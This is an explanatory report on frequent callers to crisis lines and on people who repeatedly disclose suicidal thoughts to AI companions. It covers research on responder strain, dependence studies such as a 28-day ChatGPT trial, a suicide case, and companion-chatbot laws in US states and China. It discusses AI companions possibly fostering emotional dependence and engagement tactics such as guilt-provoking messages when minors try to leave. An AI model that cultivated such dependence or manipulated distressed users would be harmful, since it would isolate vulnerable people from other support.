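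The line has since trained more responders for the unit, which had 121 in May 2024 and 179 in March 2025. Since December 2024, responders on the main line have also been allowed to end an abusive call after asking the caller once to change their behaviour, unless the responder has identified a risk of harm. People who call often but aren't abusive still get the standard risk assessment.

### Is the cause the callers or the mandate?

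Mishara and colleagues suggest that the strain may come from the crisis intervention model rather than from the callers, though they say this needs research. When someone calls about a problem that has lasted 20 years, the responder cannot resolve it in one call, so each call feels like a failure. If so, a crisis line should change its mission rather than try to manage its frequent callers.

The most common stressor in the survey by Sercombe and colleagues was being asked for more than the role could provide. In focus groups with 27 volunteers on a church-run line in Norway, the volunteers' greatest difficulty was that the work differed from what they had expected. Many had expected to prevent suicides but found that the line mainly gave continuing support to people who were lonely or mentally ill. Two of the 18 Lifeline interviewees found suicide calls easier than other calls because they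 had a clear procedure to follow and a colleague to support them.

The Dutch interviews fit this explanation less well. The Listen Line asks volunteers only to listen, not to intervene therapeutically. They still found frequent callers frustrating, and the rule against intervening made some feel powerless. Repetition may be tiring whatever volunteers are asked to do. Or volunteers may hope for progress whatever their instructions, since 13 of the 18 Lifeline interviewees said that how they felt about a shift depended on whether callers seemed to benefit.

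An organisation can change how it views frequent callers. Lifeline (2025) says its staff used to discuss whether these callers were "an issue to be solved". After its trial, it came to see being available to them, however often they call, as part of preventing suicide. This change of view may or may not make the calls less draining for responders.

Comparing frequent callers with first-time callers who have long-standing problems would help tell the two explanations apart. The first-time callers' calls should be about as draining as the frequent callers' if the mandate is to blame, and less draining if repetition is. Comparing frequent callers with everyone else would not be enough, because both explanations predict that frequent callers' calls are more draining. Lifeline's responders already fill in a form after each call, so the service could add questions about how draining the call was,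 how long the problem had lasted and whether the person had rung before. One shift from each of 110 responders would cover about 750 calls.

A trial could test the mandate directly by randomly assigning some of a line's responders to handle frequent callers in the usual way and others to offer continuing support without expecting improvement. If the second group felt less strain with similar callers, the mandate would be at least partly responsible for the strain. Either study would have to analyse abusive calls separately, and both explanations could be partly right.

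### Who carries the load when software answers?

An AI companion does not get tired of a user who returns every night, so protecting responders is not in itself a reason to limit AI use. Some of the work may still pass to people. All the studies above are about people who work on crisis lines, so what follows is inference.

Any company staff who read flagged conversations would face several of the stressors that responders describe. They would see mostly the most distressing conversations, and often would not learn what happened to the user. If the same person's conversations were flagged every few days, a reviewer would also read about the same distress repeatedly. Reviewers would miss much of what makes crisis work bearable, because they do not talk to the person. Fifteen of the 18 Lifeline interviewees said they got satisfaction from having helped someone, but a reviewer who only decides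 whether a flag was correct may get very little. Companies could give reviewers the questionnaires researchers have used with responders, and publish the results alongside the number of conversations each reviewer reads.

Redirection can also move work to crisis lines. According to Shields and colleagues, people contacted the 988 Lifeline 8.3 million times between June 2024 and July 2025, which is roughly 600,000 times a month. If AI companions' suggestions led 1,000 people to start calling twice a day, as the US line's most frequent callers did in 2020, that would add 60,000 calls a month, about a tenth of the total. When the Veterans Crisis Line rerouted its special unit's calls, it tracked waiting times but not the quality of the help. An AI company that counts only how often it displays a crisis number would also not know how good the help was.

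AI companions could also reduce the number of calls to crisis lines, if some frequent callers take their routine conversations to a companion instead. A larger share of the remaining calls would then be about suicide. In the shifts that Kitchingman and colleagues studied, suicide was the main subject of only 4% of calls, and 1% involved an imminent risk. With fewer calm calls in between, a shift could become harder even if it had fewer calls overall. Crisis lines could find out whether companions add more calls than they take away by asking callers whether a companion had suggested the call, and by tracking how the mix of calls changes.

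Families and friends may be under the most strain, particularly if an AI companion encourages someone to confide in them. Mishara and colleagues count their constant availability as an advantage, but it also makes the role hard. Responders' shifts end, and they can usually talk to a colleague or supervisor afterwards. Some of the Dutch volunteers said that anonymity helped them let go of a call afterwards. A parent who hears the same distress every night has none of these protections, and none of the studies of responders' wellbeing described here surveyed callers' relatives. A study of AI companions that followed only the users would also miss this strain, so researchers should ask the people users live with about sleep, worry and time spent giving support.

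## Who turns to AI repeatedly in distress, and does it make them dependent?

More than a million people a week may be telling ChatGPT about suicidal plans or intentions, but the weekly figures don't show how many do so repeatedly. Some heavy users of AI companions show signs of dependence. It is less clear that the AI caused their dependence, because people with more serious problems may use AI more, just as they call crisis lines more.

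### How many people, and how many return?

The best-known estimate, from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), is that about 0.15% of users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. The same share show possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, and some people are in both groups.

NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) applied the first figure to ChatGPT's 900 million users to get over 1.35 million people a week. That is about ten times the number of contacts the 988 Lifeline receives in a week, although 988 serves only the United States and ChatGPT's users are worldwide.

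The estimate could be far off in either direction. Because OpenAI's software looks for something rare, even a low rate of false alarms could greatly inflate the estimate. If it wrongly flagged one in 1,000 users who had said nothing about suicide, the false alarms would come to 0.1% of users, or two-thirds of the reported figure. On the other hand, the figure leaves out people who only hinted at suicide.

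Emotional conversations in general are much more common, making up about 3% of interactions on ChatGPT and Claude, according to company reports cited in *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026).

A weekly count doesn't show whether people are in a short crisis or have a lasting problem. The total for the year must be somewhere between 1.35 million people, if the same ones came back every week, and about 70 million, if nobody ever came back. Most people in the first case would need some kind of continuing support, while brief crisis help would better suit those in the second.

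OpenAI could measure how many people have crisis conversations in more than one week, using methods from *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*. Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) used software to label the emotional content of conversations without anyone reading them, and linked the labels to individual accounts. They also tracked about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode for three months to see how much they used it.

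Surveys give some idea of how often people turn to AI for mental health support, though not specifically in a crisis. Among Americans aged 12 to 21, 13% had asked AI for mental health advice, and about two-thirds of those did so monthly, according to HealthDay's *13 Percent of U.S. Teens, Young Adults Use Generative AI* (2025). Ueda (2026), in *Help-Seeking in the Age of AI*, surveyed 1,805 US adults aged 18 to 49 from a commercial panel, which may over-represent people who spend a lot of time online. About 35% used AI at least one day a week to discuss or deal with mental health concerns, including ordinary personal difficulties, and most of them did so on only one or two days a week.

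Ueda classed 99 people (5.5%) as heavy users. Ueda describes them as regularly spending hours on these conversations, but anyone who used AI every day qualified, even if only briefly, and 53 of the 99 used it daily. People who had thought about suicide in the past year were no more likely than others to use AI for their mental health, but they had 2.4 times the odds of being heavy users. Suicidal thoughts were also associated with frequent calling in Lifeline's records.

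Emotional use of AI, like calls to crisis lines, also seems to be concentrated in a few people. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) analysed chat histories donated by users of Replika and Character.AI, another companion app. Among users whose files had usable dates, the median number of sessions was two and the average was 28, so a few people must have returned very often.

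### Why do people choose AI in a crisis?

*Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) draws on written accounts from 53 US adults who had turned to AI during a mental health crisis, and on interviews with 16 clinicians and mental health advocates. The most common trigger was a painful event in a relationship (40%), followed by a worsening mental health condition (28%) and feeling generally overwhelmed (25%). Only four people described active suicidal thoughts.

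Three reasons for choosing AI stood out:

- 33% feared that other people would judge them;
- 32% had no professional or friend available at the time;
- 26% did not want to burden anyone.

Sometimes the person they would normally confide in was part of the problem. One woman's only support was her boyfriend, and she was having trouble with him. Another respondent was gay or transgender, had not come out, and lived among people they described as homophobic. Advising someone in that position to talk to their family could be dangerous.

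Lack of care explains only part of this. Some of those with nobody available had a regular therapist but couldn't reach them at that hour. In Ueda's survey, people who were seeing a mental health professional had about twice the odds of using AI as those who had never seen one. This lends some support to the earlier inference from frequent callers that "see a professional" will often be redundant advice.

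Crisis lines are free and open at night, yet few people seem to think of them. Ueda asked respondents to name up to three places they usually turned for help with mental health concerns. About 60% named family and nearly as many named friends, while 343 people (19%) named general AI tools and 111 (6%) named mental health chatbots. Scientific American reported that far more people named AI than the 988 Lifeline. *AI Is Changing How People Seek Mental Health Support* (Ueda-Ballmer, 2026), by the same researcher, suggests that AI may feel less intimidating or emotionally risky than contacting another person.

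That comparison is not quite a fair test of 988, because the question covered mental health concerns of any kind, and someone worried about work has no obvious reason to name a suicide line. When Ueda asked separately about seeking help for suicidal thoughts, even heavy AI users rated human professionals above AI, though they rated the two about equally for general concerns. So heavy users have not necessarily given up on human help for the most serious problems.

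After talking to the AI, 60% of Ajmani's respondents took a step the researchers considered positive. These include 22% who tried a coping technique the AI had suggested, 20% who sought professional care and 18% who talked to a friend or relative, so fewer than two in five contacted another person. Nobody reported contacting a helpline. Another 16% went to sleep, which may be a good outcome late at night.

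These results are encouraging but can't show that the AI helped. Ajmani's team recruited people through a mental health charity's website and newsletter, and asked each to describe their most memorable experience. People who had been badly harmed may have been less likely to reply. Someone who rang their therapist the next morning might have done so without the AI. The survey also covered only one episode per person, so it provides little evidence about repeated use.

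Ajmani and colleagues compare heavy reliance on AI to frequent calling and suggest that AI systems treat repeated crisis disclosures as one sign of over-reliance. But as with frequent callers, the number of contacts alone cannot show dependence.

### The 28-day trial

The largest experiment on dependence is a trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to one of three versions (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive, "engaging" voice) and one of three kinds of conversation (personal, non-personal or on any topic). Some of the personal prompts were about what the participant was grateful for.

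Participants filled in questionnaires on loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use of it. The dependence questions covered distress at being separated from the chatbot and a feeling of needing it. Problematic use meant excessive or compulsive use with harmful consequences. The table shows the estimated differences at the end of the month, adjusted for starting scores, age, gender and daily time with the chatbot. Loneliness is scored from 1 to 4 and the other measures from 1 to 5.

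| Comparison | Loneliness | Emotional dependence | Problematic use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral voice against text | −0.04 | −0.07 | −0.03 |
| Engaging voice against text | −0.03 | −0.11 | −0.04 |
| Personal topics against any topic | +0.03 | −0.06 | −0.03 |

All these differences are small, and adjusting for daily time makes them less reliable than random assignment would suggest. People with the engaging voice talked for an average of 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 minutes for text, presumably because they enjoyed it more. If longer use increases dependence, the adjustment removes the part of the voice's effect that comes from those extra minutes.

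Participants who talked to the chatbot for longer each day ended the month lonelier and more dependent on it, with more problematic use and less time spent with other people. This finding is the most relevant to repeated use, but Fang and colleagues did not assign anyone to talk for longer, so it doesn't show that longer use caused these outcomes. The heaviest user averaged 28 minutes a day, so the trial provides little evidence about people who spend hours a day with an AI companion.

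Average loneliness fell slightly over the month, and so did time spent with other people. Everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so either change could have had another cause, such as holidays or the season. The participants were not selected for distress. Nearly half worked full-time, and most had never used a companion app.

Shi and colleagues used data from the same trial to examine whether participants would rather discuss personal issues with a person or an AI. Among those assigned personal conversations, preference for people fell by 10.3% over the month and preference for AI rose by 11.6%. Among those who could talk about anything, the fall was 5.4% and the rise was 9.5%. Preferences barely changed among those assigned non-personal conversations.

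This is the best evidence that talking to AI changes where people look for support. Participants were randomly assigned a topic, and all three groups were studied over the same month, so holidays cannot easily explain the difference. Shi and colleagues argue that people often get emotional support unintentionally while using AI for something else, such as drafting a difficult email, and that a good experience then makes them more likely to choose AI next time.

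Their account resembles the unproven reinforcement argument about crisis lines, but the trial shows a change only in what people said they would prefer, not in what they did. People assigned personal topics shifted most towards preferring AI, yet scored slightly lower on dependence than those who could talk about anything. Someone can come to like AI support without finding their use hard to control or giving up other help.

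### Early signs of dependence

*Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (Suh, Hadley and Saha, 2026) followed people for much longer. Its 114 participants had taken part in a five-week experiment in 2024. Some had used AI as usual, while others had spent at least ten minutes a day talking to it about social and emotional matters, such as stress and personal struggles. Neither group reported greater dependence at the end of the five weeks.

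A year later, Suh and colleagues found no statistically significant differences between the groups in problematic use, dependence or loneliness. This is reassuring about a few weeks of moderate emotional use. But the groups had only 69 and 45 people. By a rough calculation, the study could reliably detect only a difference of about half a standard deviation or more, a fairly large effect.

The researchers mainly wanted to know why people used AI. After the experiment, participants rated four motives: escaping from problems, social contact, entertainment, and learning or getting things done. Higher scores on any of the four predicted more problematic use a year later. This association seemed to depend more on whether people used AI to manage their feelings or overcome difficulties than on how often they used it. For social motives, this kind of use accounted for 77% of the association and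 frequency for 22%.

Part of this result may come from overlap between the questionnaires. The scale for problematic use is based on one with a question about turning to AI to relieve helplessness or anxiety, which is close to asking whether people use it to manage their feelings. Participants answered both questionnaires in the same survey, so we can't tell from the study whether the problematic use or the emotional use came first. An AI company that treated every emotional conversation as a warning sign would flag many people who have no trouble controlling their use.

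Participants scored an average of 1.6 out of 5 for problematic use, and only seven scored above the midpoint. The study may have missed the people most at risk, because 74% of those who dropped out had reported a mental health condition, compared with 47% of those who stayed.

The trial and the follow-up seem to conflict on emotional conversations. People whom Fang and colleagues assigned to talk about personal topics became slightly less dependent than people who could choose any topic. But emotional use that people chose for themselves was associated with more problematic use. One possible explanation is that the troubles that lead people to seek emotional support also make their use harder to control. Another is that answering a daily prompt about gratitude is very different from turning to an AI companion in despair.

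Nguyen and colleagues looked for signs of dependence in the conversations themselves. They excluded role-play, then coded 114 conversations from 110 adults for 14 behaviours that might indicate emotional overreliance. At least one appeared in 63% of the conversations. They found harm linked to the AI relationship in 10.5%, most often negative emotions such as anger or distress.

The most common behaviour was treating the AI as a real companion. One user, for example, asked it for stories about its life as a spy. Other behaviours included sharing private details and trusting its personal advice. Behaviours closer to dependence were much rarer, so the 63% is not an estimate of how many users are dependent. In five conversations, users said they had no need to talk to other people, and in one, the coders found that the user was returning compulsively. But transcripts are a poor way to detect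 compulsion, because people rarely tell a chatbot that they tried to stay away and failed.

Five conversations contained 61% of the messages that showed any of the behaviours. The average user therefore reveals little about the few who may need a different response. Phang and colleagues likewise found that a small number of ChatGPT users accounted for a disproportionate share of the most emotional conversations.

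### Does loneliness lead to AI use, or AI use to loneliness?

Lonely people may use AI more, AI may make people lonelier, or each may reinforce the other. The evidence for the first is mixed. Shi and colleagues say that lonely people are over-represented among those who seek emotional support from AI. In Ueda's survey, however, people with no close friend to confide in were not significantly more likely to use AI for their mental health, or to use it heavily. In Suh's study of 114 people, loneliness in 2024 had almost no correlation with problematic use 14 months later. A sample of that size makes a strong link unlikely but can't rule out a weak one.

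The evidence that AI makes people lonelier comes mainly from the heavier users in the 28-day trial. Adjusting for how lonely they were at the start helps but can't account for what happened during the month. Someone whose relationship ended in the second week would probably have become lonelier and talked to the chatbot more, even if the chatbot had no effect. Studies of frequent callers have the same problem.

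People's own choices can make comparisons between voice and text misleading. On ChatGPT, Phang and colleagues found most signs of emotional engagement three to ten times as often in voice conversations as in text. But when Fang and colleagues assigned people to voice or text, the text conversations were more emotional. People who want an emotional conversation probably tend to choose voice, which would explain most of the difference on the platform.

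Loneliness and AI use could also reinforce each other. Suh and colleagues describe earlier research in which people turned to AI companions because they were lonely, and continued use seemed to deepen their disconnection from others. This is plausible, but to test it, researchers would have to assign how much people use AI. They could recruit people who already talk to AI for an hour or more a day, help a random half cut down, and measure loneliness and contact with friends over several months. They would also need to check whether those who cut down found other support or had less support overall.

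AI may also replace professional care for some people and lead others towards it. Ueda asked 511 AI users who had ever seen a mental health professional whether their visits had changed since they began using AI for the same purpose. Visits had fallen for 28%, risen for 14% and stayed the same for 57%. Among heavy users, 51% reported fewer visits. But most of the 511 had already left treatment, and people who finish therapy naturally see their therapist less. Among those still in treatment, more had increased their visits (26%) than reduced them (16%).

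### How strong is the evidence of benefit?

Researchers have better evidence of short-term benefit than of lasting benefit. According to Suh and colleagues, experiments have found that talking to an AI companion temporarily reduces loneliness, particularly when users feel heard. Other studies found that chatbots designed for mental health treatment reduced depression and distress, though their long-term effects are uncertain. These chatbots follow a planned programme, so the results may not apply to someone who turns to a general chatbot in distress.

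People also describe practical help. *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (Huang, Stodolska and Sultana, 2026) reports that Reddit users described rehearsing difficult conversations and working through their feelings with AI. One of Ajmani's respondents called the AI a "life-saving bridge" that helped them get through the night until they could ring their therapist. Such accounts deserve as much weight as accounts of harm, but in both cases nobody knows what would have happened without the AI.

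In the 28-day trial, among participants who scored high on dependence early on, those who used the engaging voice ended the month less dependent than those who used text. Personal conversations were also associated with lower dependence in this group. These comparisons were among many in the paper, so some could be due to chance, but they are a reason not to assume that a colder AI companion would be safer for someone already attached to it.

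The long-term effect of AI companions on their heaviest users is unknown, as it is for crisis lines. A user may benefit and become dependent at the same time. If an AI companion gets someone through each night while they gradually stop seeing friends, a survey after each conversation would record only the benefit.

### Sophie Rottenberg

One risk is that people tell an AI companion what they hide from everyone who could help. Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old American who had worked as a health policy analyst, died by suicide in February 2025. For months she had been confiding in ChatGPT, which played a therapist called Harry. Her parents knew that she was anxious and sleeping badly, and later that she was depressed, but she had not told them, her best friend or her human therapist how serious it was. Her family learned of the conversations months after her death, when the friend asked to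 look at her laptop. The conversations ran to nearly 1,800 pages, NPR reported.

ChatGPT had recommended the 988 Lifeline, but it is unclear whether Rottenberg contacted it. Her mother, Laura Reiley, believes the chatbot kept her daughter from opening up to other people. She may be right, but one case can't establish this, because some people who don't use AI also hide suicidal thoughts from everyone.

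Rottenberg already had a therapist, caring parents and a close friend, the kind of support an AI companion would normally recommend. None of them knew what she had told ChatGPT. An AI companion that asks only whether a user has a therapist could therefore wrongly conclude that the user has enough support. It may be more useful to ask whether the therapist knows about the suicidal thoughts.

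## What do companies and laws require at present?

Most current rules require AI companies to respond when a user expresses suicidal thoughts, usually by referring them to a crisis line. Few address users who express such thoughts repeatedly. From 2027, Colorado, Georgia and Oregon will require more than a referral for some users whose crises continue. Since July 2026, China has also required companies to act when a user shows signs of excessive dependence.

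### OpenAI's safeguards for ChatGPT

ChatGPT has shown users local helplines for some time, and parents can receive an alert if a linked teenager's account shows signs of acute distress. In May 2026, OpenAI began offering alerts for adults too. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes the steps:

1. The user nominates another adult, such as a friend, relative or carer, who has a week to accept.
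2. If software detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact. It also suggests ways for the user to start that conversation themselves.
3. Trained reviewers look at the case, ideally in under an hour.
4. If they share the concern, the contact gets a short message saying that self-harm came up and encouraging them to check in. The message includes none of the conversation.

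Either person can end the arrangement at any time. Arthur Evans, who heads the American Psychological Association, supports the feature because choosing someone in advance can make it easier to reach out and still leaves the decision to the user.

The people who most need an alert may be the least likely to set one up, because fear of judgement is one reason people turn to AI. Sophie Rottenberg, for example, might not have nominated her parents or best friend to receive an alert, as they did not know how serious her condition was.

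The feature also seems to treat each conversation separately. OpenAI describes no extra step for a user whom the software flags every few days. That person's contact could receive a series of near-identical messages that don't indicate whether the user is getting worse. Someone who mentions suicide every night in milder terms might never trigger an alert.

Human review could take a lot of work. If 1% of the roughly 1.35 million people a week who may discuss suicidal plans or intentions with ChatGPT had a contact and their cases reached the reviewers, the team would have about 80 cases an hour, around the clock. OpenAI describes the team as small and these situations as rare. The announcement came at the launch, so it includes no figures on how many alerts reviewers sent or whether the alerts helped.

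ChatGPT may also suggest a break after extended use, though OpenAI doesn't specify how long. OpenAI may give a more restricted version to users it identifies as probably under 18, according to Just Security's *China’s First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* (2026), a comparison of Chinese and US rules. In rare cases of acute distress, OpenAI may notify the police.

### Referral laws in the United States

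Legislators in 37 US states introduced about 126 chatbot bills in 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026). Twelve states now have laws on companion chatbots. All twelve require companies to detect expressions of suicidal thoughts or self-harm and refer the user to suitable help, according to *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). The laws in New York, California and Hawaii are already in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027.

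New York's law took effect on 5 November 2025. Under New York State Senate's *Prohibitions and requirements* (2025), nobody may provide an AI companion without a protocol for making reasonable efforts to detect and address suicidal thoughts, including by referring the user to a crisis service. Users must also see or hear a notice that they are not communicating with a human. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (2025) requires this notice at the start of an interaction, though no more than once a day, and at least every three hours if the interaction continues. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day, but individuals can't sue under the law, according to Manatt's *New York’s Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect*.

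California's law, California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), has applied since 1 January 2026. It contains four duties that bear on distressed users:

- **Crisis response:** the company must refer users who express suicidal thoughts or self-harm to a crisis line or similar service, and publish details of its protocol.
- **Reminders:** users whom the company knows to be minors must get a reminder at least every three hours to take a break, and that the chatbot is not human.
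- **Measurement:** the company must use "evidence-based methods" to measure suicidal thoughts.
- **Reporting:** from July 2027, the company must tell the state's Office of Suicide Prevention each year how many referrals it issued and what its protocols are.

Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. Neither state's law treats a user's repeated crisis messages differently from the first.

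In September 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, ordered seven companies, including OpenAI and Meta, to provide information on how they evaluated the safety of companion chatbots and limited harm to children and teenagers. Nearly a year later, Just Security reported that the inquiry had produced no rule, settlement or enforcement action. IAPP's *A view from DC* describes federal proposals to restrict chatbots, but the US has no dedicated law against making adults emotionally dependent on AI.

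### Which products do the laws cover?

California's definition of a companion chatbot includes any system that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship across several interactions. This could include general chatbots, which some people confide in and which a law limited to products sold as companions would miss. The law exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service or productivity.

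Oregon's definition is narrower. *Senate Bill 1546* (2026) counts a system as a companion if it is designed to simulate a sustained, human-like relationship by remembering earlier sessions, asking unprompted questions about emotional topics, and keeping up a personal dialogue. A chatbot that only responds to what users write might therefore fall outside the law, even if someone confides in it every night. Five other states, including Colorado, cover any bot that simulates human conversation, with listed exceptions.

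McQue (2026) reported in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* that technology companies were trying to shape state rules to exempt some of their main products.

Some bereaved parents think the industry has had too much influence. Lori and Avery Schott, whose daughter Annalee died by suicide at 18, told Colorado's legislators that their bill would give parents a "false sense of safety" and let companies regulate themselves, according to The Gazette's *Governor signs new regulations on AI chatbots for minors* (2026). Their objection has some merit for most of these laws, because companies write their own crisis protocols. In a summary by Colorado House Democrats, the Colorado law's sponsors stress that it requires companies to offer resources to users who express mental health struggles and bars them from using rewards to keep children engaged.

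### When a referral does not end the crisis

An earlier version of Oregon's bill, the Oregon Legislative Assembly's *A-Eng. SB 1546*, would have required the companion to keep responding with the crisis line's details after a referral until the user stopped expressing suicidal thoughts.

The final law replaced this with a more flexible duty. From 1 January 2027, companies must use "clinical best practices and expertise" to decide how a companion provides "additional intervention" for a user who continues after a referral. This at least allows for the possibility that a phone number may not be enough. But the law doesn't define the additional intervention or specify whether a user who comes back the next evening has "continued", so a company might plan only for the next few messages and treat the next day's conversation as new.

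Colorado's law, which takes effect on the same day, deals with repetition more directly. It requires companies to have a procedure for escalating "repeated or severe crisis indicators". In August 2026, the state proposed rules explaining this phrase and invited comments on them (Colorado Attorney General's Office, 2026). The draft *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (Colorado Department of Law, 2026) covers signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm risk that either recur throughout a user's interactions or show heightened risk. Recurring signs would therefore qualify even if no single message seemed especially alarming.

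The draft doesn't specify how many recurrences count or over what period, so someone who mentions suicide twice in a year and someone who does so every night could both qualify. If Colorado lets companies decide, their figures will be as hard to compare as studies of frequent callers are. The Future of Privacy Forum (2026) had asked the state in July to specify how companies should create and carry out these protocols.

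Measuring risk is another difficulty. Colorado's draft gives examples of validated methods, including the Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale and a question from a common depression questionnaire. These tools rely on a person's answers to fixed questions. Software that infers risk from a user's free-form messages would need separate validation, and the draft's definition seems to require evidence of accuracy.

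Privacy rules could also affect whether a company notices that a user keeps returning in distress. The draft would turn off the chatbot's memory of earlier sessions by default for minors, but it would let companies keep data for the minimum time needed to meet a safety obligation. A company could presumably keep a brief record of crisis conversations without using their content to personalise later ones.

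According to Tobey and colleagues, Georgia's law, which also takes effect in 2027, likewise requires escalation for repeated or severe signs of crisis. They found no such requirement in the other nine states.

### Rules on dependence

American rules on dependence mainly protect minors. In Oregon, companies must take reasonable measures to stop a companion from using rewards to maximise the time minors spend with it, and from expressing loneliness or provoking guilt when a minor wants to leave. Washington's law, which takes effect in January 2027, requires hourly reminders for minors and protocols that cover eating disorders as well as suicidal thoughts, according to MultiState's *Pacific Northwest States Pass Companion Chatbot Legislation*.

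These rules mostly limit what the AI does to keep someone talking. A minor could still become dependent on a companion that used none of these tactics, simply because it was kind and always available, and so could an adult.

Colorado's draft comes closer to the argument that some crisis lines make for limiting calls. Whether an exemption applies to certain services would depend on whether they encourage emotional dependence. To decide this, the state would consider whether they create "reinforcement loops that encourage users to return for reassurance" and whether the company tests its safeguards, such as prompts to seek support from other people.

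China's rules apply to users of all ages. The Interim Measures for AI human-like interaction services took effect on 15 July 2026 and cover services that simulate a person's character and provide ongoing emotional interaction. They exclude customer service, work assistants and similar tools that don't provide such interaction. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) sets out the duties, which include:

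- collecting necessary information from users, such as their age and a guardian or emergency contact;
- generating calming content and encouraging the user to seek help when they show extreme emotions;
- intervening and promptly telling the guardian or emergency contact when someone's life appears to be at risk;
- reminding users who show signs of excessive dependence that they are reading AI-generated content;
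- assessing the service's safety before launch, and again when it reaches one million registered users or 100,000 monthly users.

Companies must also remind every user about their usage after every two hours of continuous use. They may not make replacing social relationships or inducing dependence a goal of the service.

Chinese policy discussions often cited the lawsuit over Character.AI, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). Chen Liang, a law school dean quoted in Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026), expects the rules to move companies away from maximising engagement.

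China's duty on dependence is broad but vague. The full text, which the law firm City-Yuwa translated into Japanese as *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), does not define excessive dependence. The specific response it requires is a prominent reminder that the content comes from AI, which most dependent users presumably already know. According to Just Security, dependence is not a separate category in the safety assessment. The largest fine is 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), equal to only two days of New York's maximum daily penalty, but Chinese regulators can also order a company to stop providing the service.

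The largest Chinese companies responded by shutting down the AI characters that users had created. Doubao, which had about 345 million monthly users in March 2026, and Qwen, which had 166 million, gave about ten days' notice. Tencent's Yuanbao had already shut down its characters. Some users mourned characters modelled on dead relatives, while some parents were relieved. Smaller apps kept running, and Doubao's owner directed Doubao users to another of its companion apps. The rules may therefore have moved some dependent users to other apps without reducing their dependence.

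Just Security argues that the US should regulate dependence as a risk in its own right, for users of all ages, but acknowledges that what harmlessly comforts one person may make another dependent.

### Single messages and patterns

The table compares ChatGPT's feature with the main laws. Colorado's reminder times come from the draft rules.

| Rule | In force | Crisis response | Usage or AI reminders | Single message or pattern? |
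|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's Trusted Contact | May 2026 | Suggest helplines; alert a chosen contact after human review | Sometimes, after extended use | Single conversation |
| New York | November 2025 | Detect and refer | Everyone: at the start, up to once a day, then every three hours | Single message |
| California | January 2026 | Refer | Known minors: every three hours | Single message |
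| China | July 2026 | Calm the user; if life is at risk, intervene and tell a contact | Everyone: every two hours of continuous use | Single crisis, but a pattern for dependence |
| Oregon | January 2027 | Refer, then intervene further if the user continues | Minors: every three hours | Continued messages, over no stated period |
| Washington | January 2027 | Detect and refer | Minors: hourly | Single message |
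| Colorado | January 2027 | Refer, and escalate repeated or severe signs | Adults: daily, then every three hours; minors: always visible | Pattern, with no stated threshold |

Suppose an adult in California tells an AI companion about suicidal thoughts for 45 minutes every night for a month. If the company refers them to a crisis line all 30 times, it fully meets its duty to refer. It does not have to find out whether they called or what happened if they did. A minor with the same routine would never see a break reminder, because no session lasts three hours, even though they would spend about 270 hours with the companion over a year.

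In New York, the same person would also receive 30 notices that they were not talking to a human. In Colorado, the repetition should lead to some kind of escalation. In China, the company would have to contact someone only if it detected a clear danger to life. It would decide for itself whether nightly use counted as excessive dependence.

Such rules give companies a reason to repeat the referral whether or not it helps. In California, a company can be sued for failing to refer someone, but the law has no penalty for referring the same person too often. A repeated referral might still help on a night when the person is finally ready to call. But some repeat users of crisis text services found them scripted, and by inference, a user who has heard the same referral 29 times may find it scripted too.

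The reports required by California and Oregon also won't show whether the same person was referred repeatedly, because they will count referrals rather than people. Thirty referrals could mean 30 people in one crisis each or one person in crisis on 30 nights. If crisis conversations with AI are as concentrated as calls to crisis lines, a small group of users will account for most of the published totals, and readers won't be able to tell.

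Colorado's draft would improve on this by requiring companies to report their total number of conversations and the share of referrals that went to users who had actually expressed suicidal thoughts or a risk of self-harm. This would help show how many referrals were false alarms. The draft also suggests that companies describe how they respond to risk that builds over repeated interactions. But it neither requires nor suggests that they report how many people were referred. Companies could publish that number, along with how many people received referrals on two or more days and on ten or more days, without identifying anyone.

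The draft also makes the first report due by 1 July 2027 but requires it to cover the whole of 2027, which is presumably a mistake.

A rule based on single messages could also repeatedly refer someone to a service that has restricted them. If a caller who had reached the Samaritans limit turned to an AI companion instead, the companion could send them back to Samaritans every night.

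## When and how should an AI companion direct a user to other help?

An AI companion should give a crisis line's number when a user first mentions suicidal thoughts, and again whenever the danger seems to have grown. Once the user has seen the number many times, asking what happened after the earlier referrals will probably help more than repeating it. This is an inference, because researchers don't seem to have tested referral on people who keep returning to an AI companion in distress.

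"Redirection" covers four acts that ask very different things of the user:

| Act | What the AI companion does | What it leaves to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Showing a number | Names a crisis line and keeps talking | Deciding to call, calling, and explaining everything again |
| Refusing and showing a number | Names a crisis line and stops discussing the subject | The same, without the conversation they came for |
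| Helping the user prepare | Works out with them whom to contact, when, and what to say | Making contact |
| Warm handoff | Makes the connection and stays until someone answers | Agreeing to it, and talking |

### How often do chatbots refer users?

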